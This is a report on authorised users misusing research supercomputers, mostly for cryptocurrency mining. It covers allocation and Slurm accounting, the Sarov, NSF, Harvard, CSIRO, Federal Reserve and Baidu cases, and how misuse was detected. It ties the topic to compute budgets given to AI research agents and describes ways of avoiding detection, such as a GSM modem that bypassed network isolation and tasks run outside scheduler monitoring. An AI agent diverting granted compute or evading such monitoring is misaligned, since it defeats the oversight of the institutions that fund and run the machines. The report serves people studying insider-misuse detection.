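# Misuse of research supercomputers by trusted staff, and what it shows about computing budgets given to AI agents

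## How research computing time is granted, and what counts as misuse

A trusted user misuses research computing when they have a valid account on a shared scientific computer and run work on it that its owner did not approve. People have used such machines to mine cryptocurrency and to run personal projects. For a long time this concerned few people outside the computer centres, but it concerns more people now that AI research agents, systems that plan and run experiments themselves, also receive budgets of computing time. Human researchers have held such budgets for decades, and centres wrote the rules for them.

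### One job, from login to accounting record

A cluster is a set of computers, called nodes, that share a fast network and serve many users at once. A very large cluster is a supercomputer. In 2020, the University of Bath's own cluster had 3,000 processor cores (the units of a chip that do the calculating) and cost £1.2 million, while ARCHER, the national machine in Edinburgh, had 120,000 cores and cost £43 million (Davenport, 2026, *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers*). Frontier, at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee, is far bigger, with 9,856 nodes. Each node has a 64-core processor and hardware that the system treats as eight graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel.

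OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* describes how a piece of work moves through the machine. Suppose a climate researcher wants to run a simulation. She connects to a login node, a shared computer for editing files and preparing programs, where heavy calculation is against the rules. There she writes a short script. Its opening lines give the project whose computing time the work will use, the number of nodes she wants (say 200), the longest time the program may run (say six hours) and a name for the work, which can be anything she likes. The program and this request for processors and time are together called a job.

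She submits the job to Frontier's scheduler, a program called Slurm. The *Quick Start User Guide* from SchedMD, Slurm's developer, says that Slurm gives users access to nodes for a period, starts and monitors their work there, and manages a queue when jobs compete for the machine. On Frontier, a job's place in the queue depends mostly on how long it has waited. The centre has a mandate to favour very large jobs, so a request for 5,645 nodes or more is treated as if it had already waited eight days. A job of 91 nodes or fewer gets no such boost and can run for at most two hours in the default queue, though a separate queue lets jobs of up to 64 nodes run for up to 24 hours.

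When 200 nodes come free, the job starts. Say it finishes after five hours. OLCF then works out the charge:

node-hours = nodes requested × (end time − start time) = 200 × 5 = 1,000

A node-hour is one machine in use for one hour. The researcher is charged for five hours, not the six she asked for, but for all 200 nodes, whether or not her program kept them busy. On Frontier's hardware, the same job comes to 64,000 core-hours (one core for one hour) and 8,000 GPU-hours. Some centres, such as the Ohio Supercomputer Center (OSC), charge in these smaller units. In the example from OSC's *Job and storage charging*, a job that takes eight cores and two GPUs for an hour is charged eight core-hours plus two GPU-hours.

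The charge appears on the project's account about a day after the job ends. A job that starts on Tuesday and ends on Wednesday shows up on Thursday. If a system failure cuts off a job before its end record is written, the job is never included in the total. Project members can look up how much each of them has used. The scheduler's records also show each job's name, nodes and times.

None of this shows what the program calculated. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, point out that job logs often record only the application's name, which may be "a.out", the default name many compilers give a program. Finding out more requires other software that monitors how a job behaves.

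### How a project obtains an allocation

The 1,000 node-hours in the example came out of an allocation, an amount of computing time that a centre grants to a project, usually for a stated purpose and period. In the United States, many university researchers apply through ACCESS, a programme that shares out time on machines funded largely by the National Science Foundation. Larger requests require more paperwork. According to ACCESS's *Use credits*, an abstract is enough for up to 400,000 credits, a common unit for time on different machines. Requests for up to 1.5 million credits need a one-page description, and those for up to 3 million need three to five pages, which members of a review committee read. Anything larger goes to a full panel, which meets twice a year and reviews requests about as strictly as grant proposals.

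Reviewers assess whether the methods suit the research question, whether the planned calculations are necessary and sufficient to answer it, and whether the project will use the machine efficiently. They check the request against any research grant that supports the project, and if there is none, they judge the scientific merit themselves. Applicants must also intend to publish the work. A successful applicant gets half the credits at the start and can get the rest after a progress report. The lead researcher then exchanges credits for time on a particular machine, though its operator can still refuse.

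Other systems divide the decision differently. Programme managers at the Department of Energy allocate most of the time at NERSC, the department's computing centre in Berkeley, according to NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop, 2026) describes several ways to get time on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer. The national research council judges large applications, and the operator, SURF, handles small ones. Institutions can also contract for time directly, gain access through European programmes or help pay for the machine.

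An allocation sets a quota and a purpose. Software can enforce the quota. Once a Frontier project has used up its hours, the scheduler treats its new jobs as if they had joined the queue 30 days later than they did, and past 125% of the allocation the penalty is 365 days. At NERSC, users whose project has run out of hours and who have no other project to charge can use only a queue of the lowest priority. Limits on purpose depend on users keeping to what they agreed. Every OLCF user must accept a policy that limits work to "within the scope of the approved project" and prohibits personal use. The centre reserves the right to monitor all activity, and it can close accounts, withdraw allocations or take legal action. ACCESS expects the lead researcher to know what collaborators are doing.

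The holder of an allocation decides which calculations to run, in what order, with what program and often with which colleagues. The holder needs no further approval for these choices, and nobody at the centre approves jobs one by one. A project could hardly do research without this discretion, but it also allows misuse to go unnoticed.

### Why staff often have access without an allocation

Some people can use a cluster without ever having applied for time on it, partly because administrators need rights that ordinary users lack to install software, test nodes and repair faults. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, describes a separate management zone that only administrators may enter, which holds the scheduler and the job logs. Depending on the configuration, full rights on one compute node may give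 full rights on all the others. An administrator with such rights can start a program on a node directly, and SchedMD warns that tasks started by remote login run outside Slurm's monitoring and control. Such a program doesn't have to wait in the queue and may not be charged to any project.

The rest of the reason is that laboratories generally buy supercomputers for their own staff. ACCESS accepts applicants from federally funded research centres only if their employer does not typically provide suitable machines, which implies that many employers do. Copos and Peisert write that users at closed centres are typically employees who have passed strict vetting, while open centres put less familiar users through a formal application. At a closed centre, then, checks on the person may largely replace the project review done elsewhere. Such checks can establish that someone is fit to hold an account,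 but not what that person will run on it.

### How mining turns computing time into money

A cryptocurrency has no central bank to keep its ledger. Volunteers called miners do it, and the network pays them in new coins. In Bitcoin, the best-known case, a miner gathers recent transactions into a block, adds an arbitrary number, and puts the whole through a formula that yields an unpredictable result. If the result falls below a target, the miner wins the reward for that block. If not, the miner changes the number and tries again, many billions of times. No known shortcut beats guessing, so average income depends on the miner's share of all the guesses:

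expected income per day = (own guesses per second ÷ the whole network's guesses per second) × coins paid out per day × price of a coin

The network makes the target harder as more machines join, so the daily payout stays roughly steady and is split among more miners. This competition tends to push income down towards the cost of electricity and equipment, and anyone with ordinary hardware and an ordinary power bill may well lose money. A user of a research cluster can still profit, because the institution pays for the electricity and equipment. Copos and Peisert note that a large installation's energy costs can easily reach a few million dollars a year.

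Mining requires continual communication with outside networks. Each block builds on the one before, so a miner needs up-to-date information and has to announce a solution before a rival does. Most small miners join a pool, whose server hands out portions of the guessing and pays for each contribution, but this also requires regular messages in both directions. In the design that Guo and colleagues describe, only the zone where users log in connects directly to outside networks, so someone who wants to mine on the compute nodes has to find or build a connection to the outside. An unauthorised physics simulation can run for weeks without one.

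Coins also differ in the hardware they suit. Chips built only for that purpose have dominated Bitcoin mining for more than a decade, and supercomputers compete with them very badly. Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, suited graphics processors until the network abandoned mining in 2022. Monero's designers chose a calculation that favours ordinary processors. Whether a node-hour is worth stealing for mining therefore depends on the coin and the year.

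### Four things that are easy to confuse

Diversion is the use of granted computing time for a purpose the grant does not cover. The clearest kind is diversion for personal gain, in which the user mines cryptocurrency and keeps it, or runs calculations for a paying customer. The institution pays for the computing, and the user can hardly have believed that the grant allowed it.

A side project also falls outside the approved purpose, but the user does it out of curiosity or for its possible scientific value rather than for money. OLCF's policy makes no exception for good motives. Employers do tolerate some private use of their equipment. Jefferson Lab, a US physics laboratory, lets staff read the news, check air fares or teach themselves something on its computers during breaks. Whether such use is tolerated depends partly on scale, and ten thousand node-hours is far more than ten minutes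 at a desktop machine. It also matters whether the user could have asked for the time. Somebody eligible for ACCESS can get a small allocation by submitting an abstract, which makes it harder to excuse a large project that the user never mentioned.

Wasteful use of computing time for an approved purpose is not diversion. If a researcher reserves 100 nodes and runs on only one, NERSC charges for all 100. A job that crashes because of a programming mistake still counts against a Frontier allocation. Both jobs do little for science, but each project used its own hours for the purpose the centre approved. Some cases fall between waste and diversion. For example, NERSC may suspend users who run production work in its testing queue, even if the work is what the project promised.

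Guo and colleagues' list of threats to high-performance computing (HPC) includes software bugs, accidental misconfiguration, and "applications that are not aligned with the HPC mission". Grouping these makes sense for someone who has to keep a machine running, since they can all slow it down or stop it. But the last category is too broad for judging a person, because it covers both cryptocurrency mining and an unapproved simulation.

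Break-ins by outsiders are a separate category. In May 2020 intruders used stolen login credentials to enter nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom and mine the cryptocurrency Monero, according to INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute. The motive is uncertain. EGI (2020), a federation of European research data centres, mentioned mining software only "in some instances", and Davenport, who led the response at Bath, thinks the mining might well have been camouflage for something else.

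Either way, the intruders had stolen trusted users' credentials, so the episode is not evidence about misuse by those users. Because an intruder's job can run under a real user's name, investigators cannot use the accounting record alone to prove that the account's owner submitted a suspicious job.

This report covers the conduct of authorised users, people with valid accounts and permission to run jobs, and leaves out outsiders and mere waste. Their cases bear on what happens when a trusted party, whether an employee, a visiting scientist or an AI research agent, has computing time and some choice in how to use it.

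## Establishing what happened: the Sarov nuclear centre case

The best-known case of trusted staff misusing research computers took place at the Russian Federal Nuclear Centre in Sarov, a closed city about 400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet scientists built their first nuclear weapon there, and the centre still works on nuclear weapons. In 2017 three of its employees used its computers to mine cryptocurrency. The centre disclosed this in February 2018, and a court in Sarov sentenced the three men in September and October 2019.

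Accounts of the case differ on whether security stopped an attempt in time or the operation went on for months, and on whether the men used a supercomputer or idle work computers to mine Bitcoin. Much of the disagreement goes away once one puts the accounts in order of date and checks who was speaking in each.

### The first reports, in February 2018

On 9 February 2018 a spokeswoman for the centre, Tatiana Zalesskaya, told the Russian news agency Interfax that several employees had made "an attempt" to use its computers for personal purposes, including mining. She called them "bungling miners" and said their activities "were stopped in time", AFP reported in *Russians held for 'mining bitcoin' at top nuclear lab* (2018). She did not say how many people the authorities had detained. The centre's press release also did not give the date of the incident, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia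 Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*. Fox Business reported two arrests in *Russian nuke researchers arrested for illicit crypto-mining* and added that the Russian agencies had not said whether the employees made any money.

The centre was describing a breach of its own security, so it had a reason to make the affair sound small. Calling the activity an "attempt" made it sound small, and because the centre gave no date, nobody outside could tell whether the activity had lasted an hour or several months.

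Two more dramatic claims came through Mash, a news channel on the messaging app Telegram. RFE/RL's *Russian Nuclear Supercomputer 'Caught Mining Bitcoin'* relayed Mash's report that, according to the centre's press service, an employee alerted security by trying to connect the supercomputer to the internet. This is plausible, since mining needs an outside connection and the centre kept its supercomputers on a network without one. Mash also claimed that two engineers faced charges of treason, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Meduza's *The dangers of mining cryptocurrency at work* attributed this to Mash, which it described as tabloid-affiliated, and added that the centre would not specify the charges. The offences that the press listed in 2019 were all computer crimes, which is a reason not to rely much on Mash alone, though it doesn't refute the story about the alarm.

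Igor Pastukhov of the law firm YUST could also only guess at the charges. He told the newspaper Kommersant that prosecutors might charge the engineers with causing property damage by abuse of trust, because they had used up the centre's electricity and computing resources. He also suggested a new offence of harming critical information infrastructure. YUST published his comments as *Bitcoin minings the Nuclear physics* (2018). Neither offence was among those reported at sentencing. The infrastructure offence came into force only in January 2018, after the mining had ended, but Pastukhov could hardly have known the mining came first, because the centre had not said when it took place.

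### The verdicts of autumn 2019

The court's press service gave journalists a much fuller account. It said that Andrei Rybkin and two co-workers had begun mining in May 2017 on unused work computers reached through the institute's local network, according to Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies*. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019), citing court materials seen by Interfax, reports that the mining took place between May and September 2017, mostly at night.

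The three men received very different sentences:

| Defendant | Date | Sentence | Offences reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denis Baykov | 17 September 2019 | Fine of 450,000 roubles (about $7,000) | Illegal access to computer information; breaking the rules for operating computers |
| Andrei Shatokhin | Mid-October 2019 | Four years, suspended, and a fine | Press reports did not list his separately |
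| Andrei Rybkin | Announced 24 October 2019 | Three years and three months in a penal colony, and a fine of 200,000 roubles | Illegal access to computer information; breaking the operating rules; spreading a harmful program |

Meduza reported Rybkin's term as three years, but Interfax quoted a court spokesperson who gave it as three years and three months. Journalists reported these sentences within days or weeks of the trial court's ruling, and a later appeal could have changed them.

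The mining took place in 2017 and the centre disclosed it in 2018, so "the 2018 case" is a misleading name. Copies of The Moscow Times' reports from October 2019 now have web addresses dated 2025 and 2026, and a reader could easily mistake them for news of a second case.

### How the mining worked

The most detailed description is in *Crimes Related to Cryptocurrencies* (2021), by the Russian legal scholars Russkevich and Malygin. They summarise a Sarov judgment of 17 September 2019 against an employee they call only "B." The court, date and initial match Baykov.

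B. knew that the institute prohibited staff from connecting its internal network to the internet and from running software that an internal commission had not approved. He still linked several of the institute's servers into a single device for mining and attached a GSM modem, which reaches the internet over the mobile phone network. He used the modem to download a mining program and a second program, eth-proxy, which fetched portions of the guessing from a mining pool, collected the servers' results and sent them back. For several weeks, mainly at night, he started the mining from inside the institute's building. The court found that the other participants directly supervised his work, which may partly explain why he got the lightest sentence.

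Computers on the isolated network reached a mining pool through a modem that B. added. The network had no outside connection, and a rule forbade adding one. The modem's connection bypassed any outside link the institute had. A mobile connection was probably enough, because a miner and a pool exchange short messages rather than large files. With a proxy to hand out the work, one modem could presumably serve all the linked servers.

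The name eth-proxy also suggests that the men were mining Ether, although nearly every headline referred to Bitcoin. Ether would have made more sense in 2017, when Bitcoin was practical to mine only with purpose-built chips. Journalists may have written "Bitcoin" because their readers knew the name.

Russkevich and Malygin report a conviction only for breaking the operating rules, under Article 274 of the Russian criminal code. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019) also reported a conviction for illegal access to computer information, citing the court's website. The website may have listed the charges rather than the final verdict, but that is a guess.

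### Attempt or operation

Alexei Kovalyov, a lawyer for one of the defendants, contradicted the centre's first statement. He told Russian state media that the men had developed special software to avoid detection and had mined some bitcoins before they were caught. "They were not detained on the first day they began to mine," he said, according to The Moscow Times, which cited the television channel RT. A defence lawyer has little reason to invent a story in which his client planned carefully and succeeded for a while, and the court's dates also support his account. The centre may have stopped the men "in time" to prevent something worse, such as a leak of secrets, but only after they had mined some bitcoins.

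Kovalyov's remark may also explain the offence The Moscow Times described when it wrote that Rybkin had spread a "harmful computer virus". The Russian offence covers much more than viruses. Russkevich explains in *Criminal Law and "Digital Crime"* (2022) that Article 273 applies to anyone who creates, uses or distributes a program meant to destroy, block, alter or copy information without authorisation, or to disable its protection. A court in the city of Biysk applied it to someone who activated an unlicensed copy of Microsoft Office with a key downloaded from the internet. Software written to hide mining from the centre's security staff could well fall under the same article, and nothing in the reports suggests a virus that spread by itself.

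It is less clear how long the mining lasted. Journalists, drawing on court materials, gave the period as May to September, but the judgment against B. refers to several weeks. Both could be true if the longer period includes the preparations, or if B. took part in only some of the mining. The safest conclusion is that the scheme lasted up to five months and that at least one of the men mined for several weeks of that time.

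### Was it the supercomputer?

In 2011 the centre switched on a machine capable of one petaflop, a thousand trillion calculations per second, which Russian television ranked twelfth in the world at the time. Press reports of the mining usually mentioned this machine, and several stated that the men had used a supercomputer. Journalists reported two versions of what the court's press service said, so its account doesn't settle whether they did. The Moscow Times, citing the press service's comments to the agency RIA Novosti, reported that Baykov had tried to mine on one of the supercomputers. Meduza reported the press service as saying that the men had mined on unused work computers.

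The judgment supports the second version, though not conclusively. B. had to assemble his mining device from separate servers, which would have been strange if he had access to a supercomputer that was already assembled. The network that the institute later had to inspect was its internal local network. But a supercomputer is itself a large set of linked servers, and the summary of the judgment doesn't include the source of B.'s servers. The court record is therefore not enough to show that Sarov was a case of mining on a nuclear weapons supercomputer.

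### What the damage figure measures

The three published figures for the damage are consistent. Russkevich and Malygin give 1,140,157 roubles and 10 kopecks. At the exchange rate of the time, about 64 roubles to the dollar, this matches the $17,700 reported by The Moscow Times. Meduza reported more than a million roubles, but its dollar figure of $15,605 converts only the round million.

B.'s changes breached the conditions of the institute network's certificate of compliance with security requirements, so the institute had to have the network certified again ahead of schedule. The court counted the price of recertification as the damage and included nothing for electricity or computing time. Recertification would have cost the same if the men had mined for one night, so the figure doesn't measure how much computing they used.

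Prosecutors had a reason to look for a loss of this size because Article 274 applies only where the damage exceeds one million roubles, as Russkevich notes. The cost of recertification brought the total just above that threshold. An employee who did the same thing on a network that needed no certificate might have caused too little damage for a conviction under this article. Russkevich found that the authorities register only isolated cases under Article 274 each year. The Sarov centre said in 2018 that such mining had become frequent at Russian companies with a lot of computing power. It may have said this to make its own case look less embarrassing, but the low number of prosecutions is weak evidence against the claim, since many incidents would fall below the threshold or never reach the police.

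### How much they earned, and how the centre found out

Kovalyov said that the men had mined some coins, but neither he nor the court's press service is on record as giving an amount. Working it out would require the number and type of servers, which Russkevich and Malygin's summary doesn't give. A Russian court can convict without this information. Russkevich and Malygin also describe the case of a former employee of a publishing house in Oryol who had put a mining script on its website and earned 0.03225 Monero, worth a few dollars. The appeal court accepted that he had acted for gain and did not require proof that he could turn the coins into money.

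How the mining was discovered is harder to reconstruct. The centre's only explanation, which reached the public through Mash, is that an attempt to connect the supercomputer to the internet alerted security. If that means the first connection, it conflicts with the judgment, since B. could not have mined for weeks without one. The explanation might refer to a later connection, or it might be a badly simplified account of how somebody found the modem. The centre's staff could not have seen the modem's traffic by monitoring the institute's own internet link, because the traffic didn't go through it. They might have noticed a radio signal, the unusual load on the servers or the modem itself. It is also unclear why about five months passed between the end of the mining and the centre's announcement.

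### Why vetting and isolation were not enough

The Sarov centre had the main protections that a closed computing facility relies on. The state trusted its staff to work at a nuclear weapons laboratory, the city restricts its residents' travel, and the centre kept its internal network off the internet. Three employees still ran a mining scheme there, which the court dated from May to September.

Isolation works best against people outside the building. Someone inside with access to the servers could defeat it with a modem, and the rule against doing so worked only if he obeyed it. The certificate did not prevent this either, because it recorded that the network met certain conditions when it was inspected, and B. changed the network afterwards.

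Vetting has a different weakness. At a weapons laboratory, its main purpose is presumably to find people who might betray secrets, and the reported offences do not include passing any on. Someone unwilling to help a foreign government may still see little harm in using idle servers at night. But the modem that carried the mining traffic also opened a route by which secrets could have left, so the harm to the centre was greater than such a person might suppose. The centre would have needed to monitor how its servers were used at night, however much it trusted its staff.

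## Noticing misuse: three cases on scientific supercomputers

It is unclear how the Sarov centre found its miners. Three cases from the United States and Australia offer better, though uneven, evidence of how institutions notice such misuse. A government investigator summarised one case, a court in Sydney heard another, and journalists reconstructed the third from an email.

### Bitcoin at two centres funded by the National Science Foundation

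The best account of the case is a one-page *Closeout Memorandum* from the National Science Foundation (NSF) Office of Inspector General, which investigates misuse of the foundation's money independently of its management. The office withheld the names of the user, the two supercomputing centres and the user's home institution. The memo is undated, but its case number, A13060073, probably means the office opened the file in June 2013.

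The user had valid accounts at both centres and could run jobs on time allocated to NSF-funded projects. He used some of that time to mine Bitcoin. One weekend, staff at one of the centres noticed odd behaviour in his account, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection at once and began checking whether someone had taken over the account.

That was sensible to check, because the centre could not tell from the connection alone whether it was dealing with its own user or a thief. The intruders of 2020, for example, apparently used logins stolen from members of universities in Canada, China and Poland, according to ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*.

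Staff contacted the user, who replied that he had started the processes himself as part of his research. This meant that staff had no break-in to investigate and only had to find out what the processes were doing, which turned out to be mining Bitcoin.

The centre then alerted the other NSF supercomputing centres, which checked the user's recent activity on their own machines. One of them found more Bitcoin mining under his account and established that he had started it remotely, from his home and office computers in another state. Both centres stopped everything he was running and froze his accounts and those of his whole research group. The memo contains no suggestion that his colleagues took part and no reason for freezing their accounts. Perhaps the centres wanted to stop him from carrying on through a colleague's account. But people who had apparently done nothing wrong lost access to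 the machines they needed for their work.

After hearing about the case, the user's home institution searched its own computers and found that he had been mining there too, this time for Litecoin. As far as the memo shows, only one of the three institutions where he mined noticed without help, and the other two found the mining after they had his name to search for. One user at three institutions is a very small sample, and the mining at his home institution may have been too slight to stand out, but this is the only evidence from any of these cases of how easily a centre can miss a miner.

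In a March report to Congress, the NSF Office of Inspector General (2014) gave a slightly different version of his excuse, which was that he was conducting tests on the computers. Neither university had authorised any tests. He may have changed his story, or the office may have summarised the same explanation in two ways.

Both universities also noted that he had connected remotely and might have tried to conceal what he was doing, in one case by reaching a supercomputer through "a mirror site in Europe". Remote access is weak evidence of concealment, since most users of a national centre work elsewhere. Connecting through Europe is harder to explain as part of an honest test. This may have been the foreign connection that staff noticed that weekend, in which case his attempt to hide exposed him, but that connection could just as well have been to a mining pool.

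### What happened after the press stopped reporting

The researcher's government-wide suspension was a temporary measure that kept him out of federal grants and contracts during an investigation, but most readers who have heard of this case probably believe that the US government banned him in 2014. CoinDesk's *US Government Bans Researcher for Supercomputer Bitcoin Mining* (2014) put it that way that June, and Fox News ended its story with the suspension. Both relied on the inspector general's March report, which was accurate when it came out but preceded the end of the investigation.

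By September 2014, the NSF Office of Inspector General (2014) had told Congress that there was too little evidence to establish criminal intent. It recommended that NSF debar the researcher for three years, which would exclude him from federal funding during that time. It also recommended that NSF recover the cost of the mining and treat the bitcoins as income from the grants.

NSF first proposed debarring the researcher for five years, a harsher penalty than its inspector general had asked for. After negotiating with NSF, he accepted a voluntary exclusion of 18 months and did 100 hours of community service, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Semiannual Report* (2016). NSF did not receive the proceeds from the sale of the bitcoins until the six months covered by the office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018).

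The researcher therefore lost access to federal funding for 18 months, by agreement and without a prosecution. Anyone who cites the case as a precedent should cite that period rather than a "ban". CoinDesk's description of him as an NSF researcher is also misleading, because he belonged to another institution and used machines that NSF paid for.

### Dogecoin on Harvard's Odyssey cluster

In February 2014 James Cuff, Harvard's assistant dean for research computing, emailed the users of Odyssey, a cluster that the university's scientists shared. Somebody had set up a Dogecoin mining operation there, "consuming significant resources in order to participate in a mining contest". *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation*, an article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, published parts of the email, and almost everything written about the case since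 is based on that article or the email.

Dogecoin had started as a joke about an internet meme, but people could exchange it for real money. Wired's *Harvard researcher caught mining dogecoins. Much regret. Many discipline* pointed out that ordinary processors could still mine it, so it suited a machine like Odyssey, which had 14,000 processor cores. David Simmons-Duffin, who had taken his doctorate at Harvard, told the Crimson that a typical job on the cluster could generate as much data in eight hours as a personal computer would in a year. That is equivalent to about 1,100 personal computers running at once.

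The timing may also have had a financial motive. Miners had just produced half of all the dogecoins planned at the time, and the reward for mining fell at that point. Timothy Peterson, a Harvard postdoctoral fellow who invested in the currency, told the Crimson that the price was expected to double shortly afterwards, but it rose less than that.

Harvard never publicly identified the miner. The Crimson referred to "a member of the Harvard community", and Cuff and his colleagues declined to say more. Wired called the person a researcher, while International Business Times' *Harvard University Student Caught Abusing 14,000-Core Supercomputer to Mine Dogecoins* called the person a student without giving a source. None of these articles includes an explanation from the miner. The title of insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* suggests that an outsider seized the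 machine, but the Crimson described someone who already had access, which Harvard then revoked.

Within about a week, according to the Crimson, the miner had lost access to "any and all research computing facilities on a fully permanent basis". Cuff reminded the other users that they could not use the cluster for private gain or for anything unrelated to research. Wired quoted him as adding that this applied whether or not the activity brought any gain. None of the reports mentions the police.

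How Harvard noticed the mining is the least certain part of the story. The Crimson did not explain it. Wired wrote that mining keeps a processor working non-stop and that this eventually caught the attention of "the powers-that-be". That may be right, but Wired could not reach Cuff, and its reporter may have inferred it from how mining works.

In another version, a fellow user of Odyssey spotted the anomaly. This is plausible, because researchers waiting for a cluster have good reason to wonder who is using it. But the claim doesn't appear in the articles by the Crimson, Wired, International Business Times or insideHPC. International Business Times reported that somebody had posted Cuff's email on Reddit, so the claim may have come from a discussion there. Without a named witness or a statement from Harvard, it remains a rumour.

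### Ether and Monero at CSIRO

The third case involved a support worker, Jonathan Khoo, whom Australia's national science agency, the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), hired as an IT contractor in January 2018. He worked on data archiving and software support, and had access to the agency's servers and supercomputers for this work, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020). Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that he worked at CSIRO's site in Marsfield, a suburb of Sydney.

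Khoo must have begun mining within weeks of his arrival. According to iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer*, the magistrate who sentenced him, Erin Kennedy, said he had installed and run 2,903 command scripts on two high-performance computers, along with a mining program called Claymore Dual Miner. She said the mining lasted just over a month in early 2018. Khoo mined both Ether and Monero, so he could in principle have used both graphics processors and ordinary ones.

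CSIRO noticed the misuse when it detected what the police described as "a serious impairment of its infrastructure", which it immediately reported to them. The police did not explain what the impairment was. Kennedy gave a milder account, saying that the mining had reduced the computers' performance and CSIRO's productivity but had done no "permanent impairment" to the agency's operations. The Royal Australian Navy and a cardiac research institute also used the machines, and the police listed pulsar astronomy, medical research and climate modelling among the work that lost computing power.

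There is no public account of how the slow computers led to Khoo. Thousands of scripts would presumably have left traces, and finding him evidently didn't take long, because police searched his home in March 2018. They took a laptop, a phone, employee ID cards and data files, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Government employee charged with using government IT systems to mine for cryptocurrency* (2019). Khoo admitted his guilt almost immediately afterwards.

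Even with a confession, the case took another two and a half years. Prosecutors brought it to court in May 2019, with one charge of modifying data without authorisation to cause impairment and another of modifying restricted data. In February 2020 Khoo pleaded guilty to the first charge, which carries a maximum of ten years in prison. In September 2020 Kennedy sentenced him to 15 months, which he could serve in the community, and 300 hours of community service. She called his conduct "reckless" on such a complex system and said he had broken CSIRO's trust, but accepted that he was "incredibly remorseful".

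The slowdown that exposed Khoo also mattered to his prosecution, because the more serious offence concerned impairment. If he had mined less intensively, CSIRO might have taken longer to notice and prosecutors might have had a harder time proving that offence. By the institutions' own estimates, the NSF user consumed computing that cost more than twice as much as Khoo's, but nobody prosecuted him. The severity of the sanction evidently depended on much more than the amount of computing used.

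### How useful each signal is

An outside connection was the most informative signal, because a miner can hardly do without one. Detecting it doesn't require unusual tools. In *Cryptocurrency mining in Higher Ed*, a message to a mailing list for university security staff, Rich Graves (2021) thought it "still fairly easy" to find major mining operations. Graves explained that staff can use freely available detection rules or search network records of which outside addresses computers look up and contact.

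But scientists also have good reasons to connect to other countries, such as fetching data or working with colleagues. The NSF centre had to notice that this connection was unusual for the account, and then find out what caused it. The method also fails if the traffic never crosses the institution's own network, as with the modem at Sarov.

High processor load is a poorer signal of misuse, because a large simulation can also keep thousands of cores fully occupied for days. If load did reveal the Harvard miner, somebody must have found it excessive for that user or wondered why it never dropped.

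CSIRO had a more definite sign, since its computers were performing worse than they should. Whether mining has this effect depends partly on how it is run. A mining program that shares nodes with other people's jobs competes with them and slows them down. One that has its nodes to itself makes everyone else wait longer in the queue, which is easy to mistake for ordinary demand. A patient miner who used only idle nodes might cause neither problem.

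Attention from other people is harder to assess, since the Harvard rumour is the only example of a fellow user raising the alarm. In the NSF case, though, one institution's warning to others took very little effort and led to two further discoveries. If the centre had closed the account without warning anyone else, the user might have gone on mining elsewhere.

The institutions also responded to their suspicions differently. The NSF centre asked the user for an explanation before it knew that he was mining. This quickly showed whether the account had been stolen or its owner was misusing it, but it also alerted him. The centre reduced that risk by cutting the connection first. CSIRO called the police, who had Khoo's laptop and phone when he confessed. A centre has good reason to ask the owner early if it still suspects a stolen account, but may prefer to secure the evidence first if it expects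 a prosecution.

These three cases became public because the institutions took formal action or because an email leaked. Many others probably never became public. Graves wrote that anyone who has run a widely available cluster has seen students and staff mine Bitcoin "just as a test", the same excuse the NSF user gave, and that full-time IT staff sometimes do it too. This is one practitioner's impression, and he may have exaggerated, though he had no obvious reason to. Information Age also mentioned a police investigation in early 2018 of two IT workers at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, but it reported no outcome, so this can't count as a proven case.

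The published accounts don't describe anyone discovering the mining by comparing a user's jobs with the purpose of the user's access. Such a comparison was possible, because the NSF user's computing time was allocated to particular projects and Khoo's job description gave him no reason to run mining software. Staff at the NSF centre asked what the processes were for only after they noticed a strange connection. The answer was then easy to judge, because Bitcoin mining was plainly not part of the project. If the user had run an unapproved scientific simulation instead, the centre would probably have had no reason to ask.

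## Estimating how long misuse lasted and what it cost

An institution that has found a miner needs to know how long the mining went on and how much it cost. Nobody has published a start date for the NSF-funded mining or the Harvard mining, so those cases are of little help in estimating duration. The dates are better documented in three cases on ordinary servers, at a central bank, an internet company and a payments firm.

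### Bitcoin on a Federal Reserve server

Nicholas Berthaume was a communications analyst at the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank, and had access to some of its servers. He installed software on one of them that connected it to the Bitcoin network, and changed security settings so he could reach the server from home. When investigators confronted him, he denied knowing about it. He later deleted the software remotely, but forensic analysis confirmed his involvement, according to Bialek (2017), in *Statement of Mark Bialek, Inspector General for the Board of Governors*. The Board fired him, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, the unlawful conversion of government property. In January 2017 a court gave him 12 months' probation and a $5,000 fine.

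The mining lasted from March 2012 to June 2014, according to court documents cited in CoinDesk's *Federal Reserve Staffer Fined for Mining Bitcoins at Work*. That is about 27 months, far longer than any other case with known dates. Bialek did not say how the Board noticed the mining.

Berthaume was probably helped by using a lone office server rather than a research cluster. No scientists were queuing for it, and no project had a quota of hours that his program could use up. The mining may also have become nearly worthless partway through, because purpose-built Bitcoin chips reached the market in 2013, and he may simply have left the program running.

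### Monero on Baidu's search servers

CnTechPost (2020) gives the fullest account of the court's ruling on An Bang, an engineer in the department that maintained the search engine of Baidu, the Chinese internet company. Late on 26 January 2018, An uploaded a mining script from his work account and had Baidu's servers download it in batches. He repeated this several times, the last on 30 May, and ended up controlling 155 servers. They mined Monero through a website that paid him in bitcoin.

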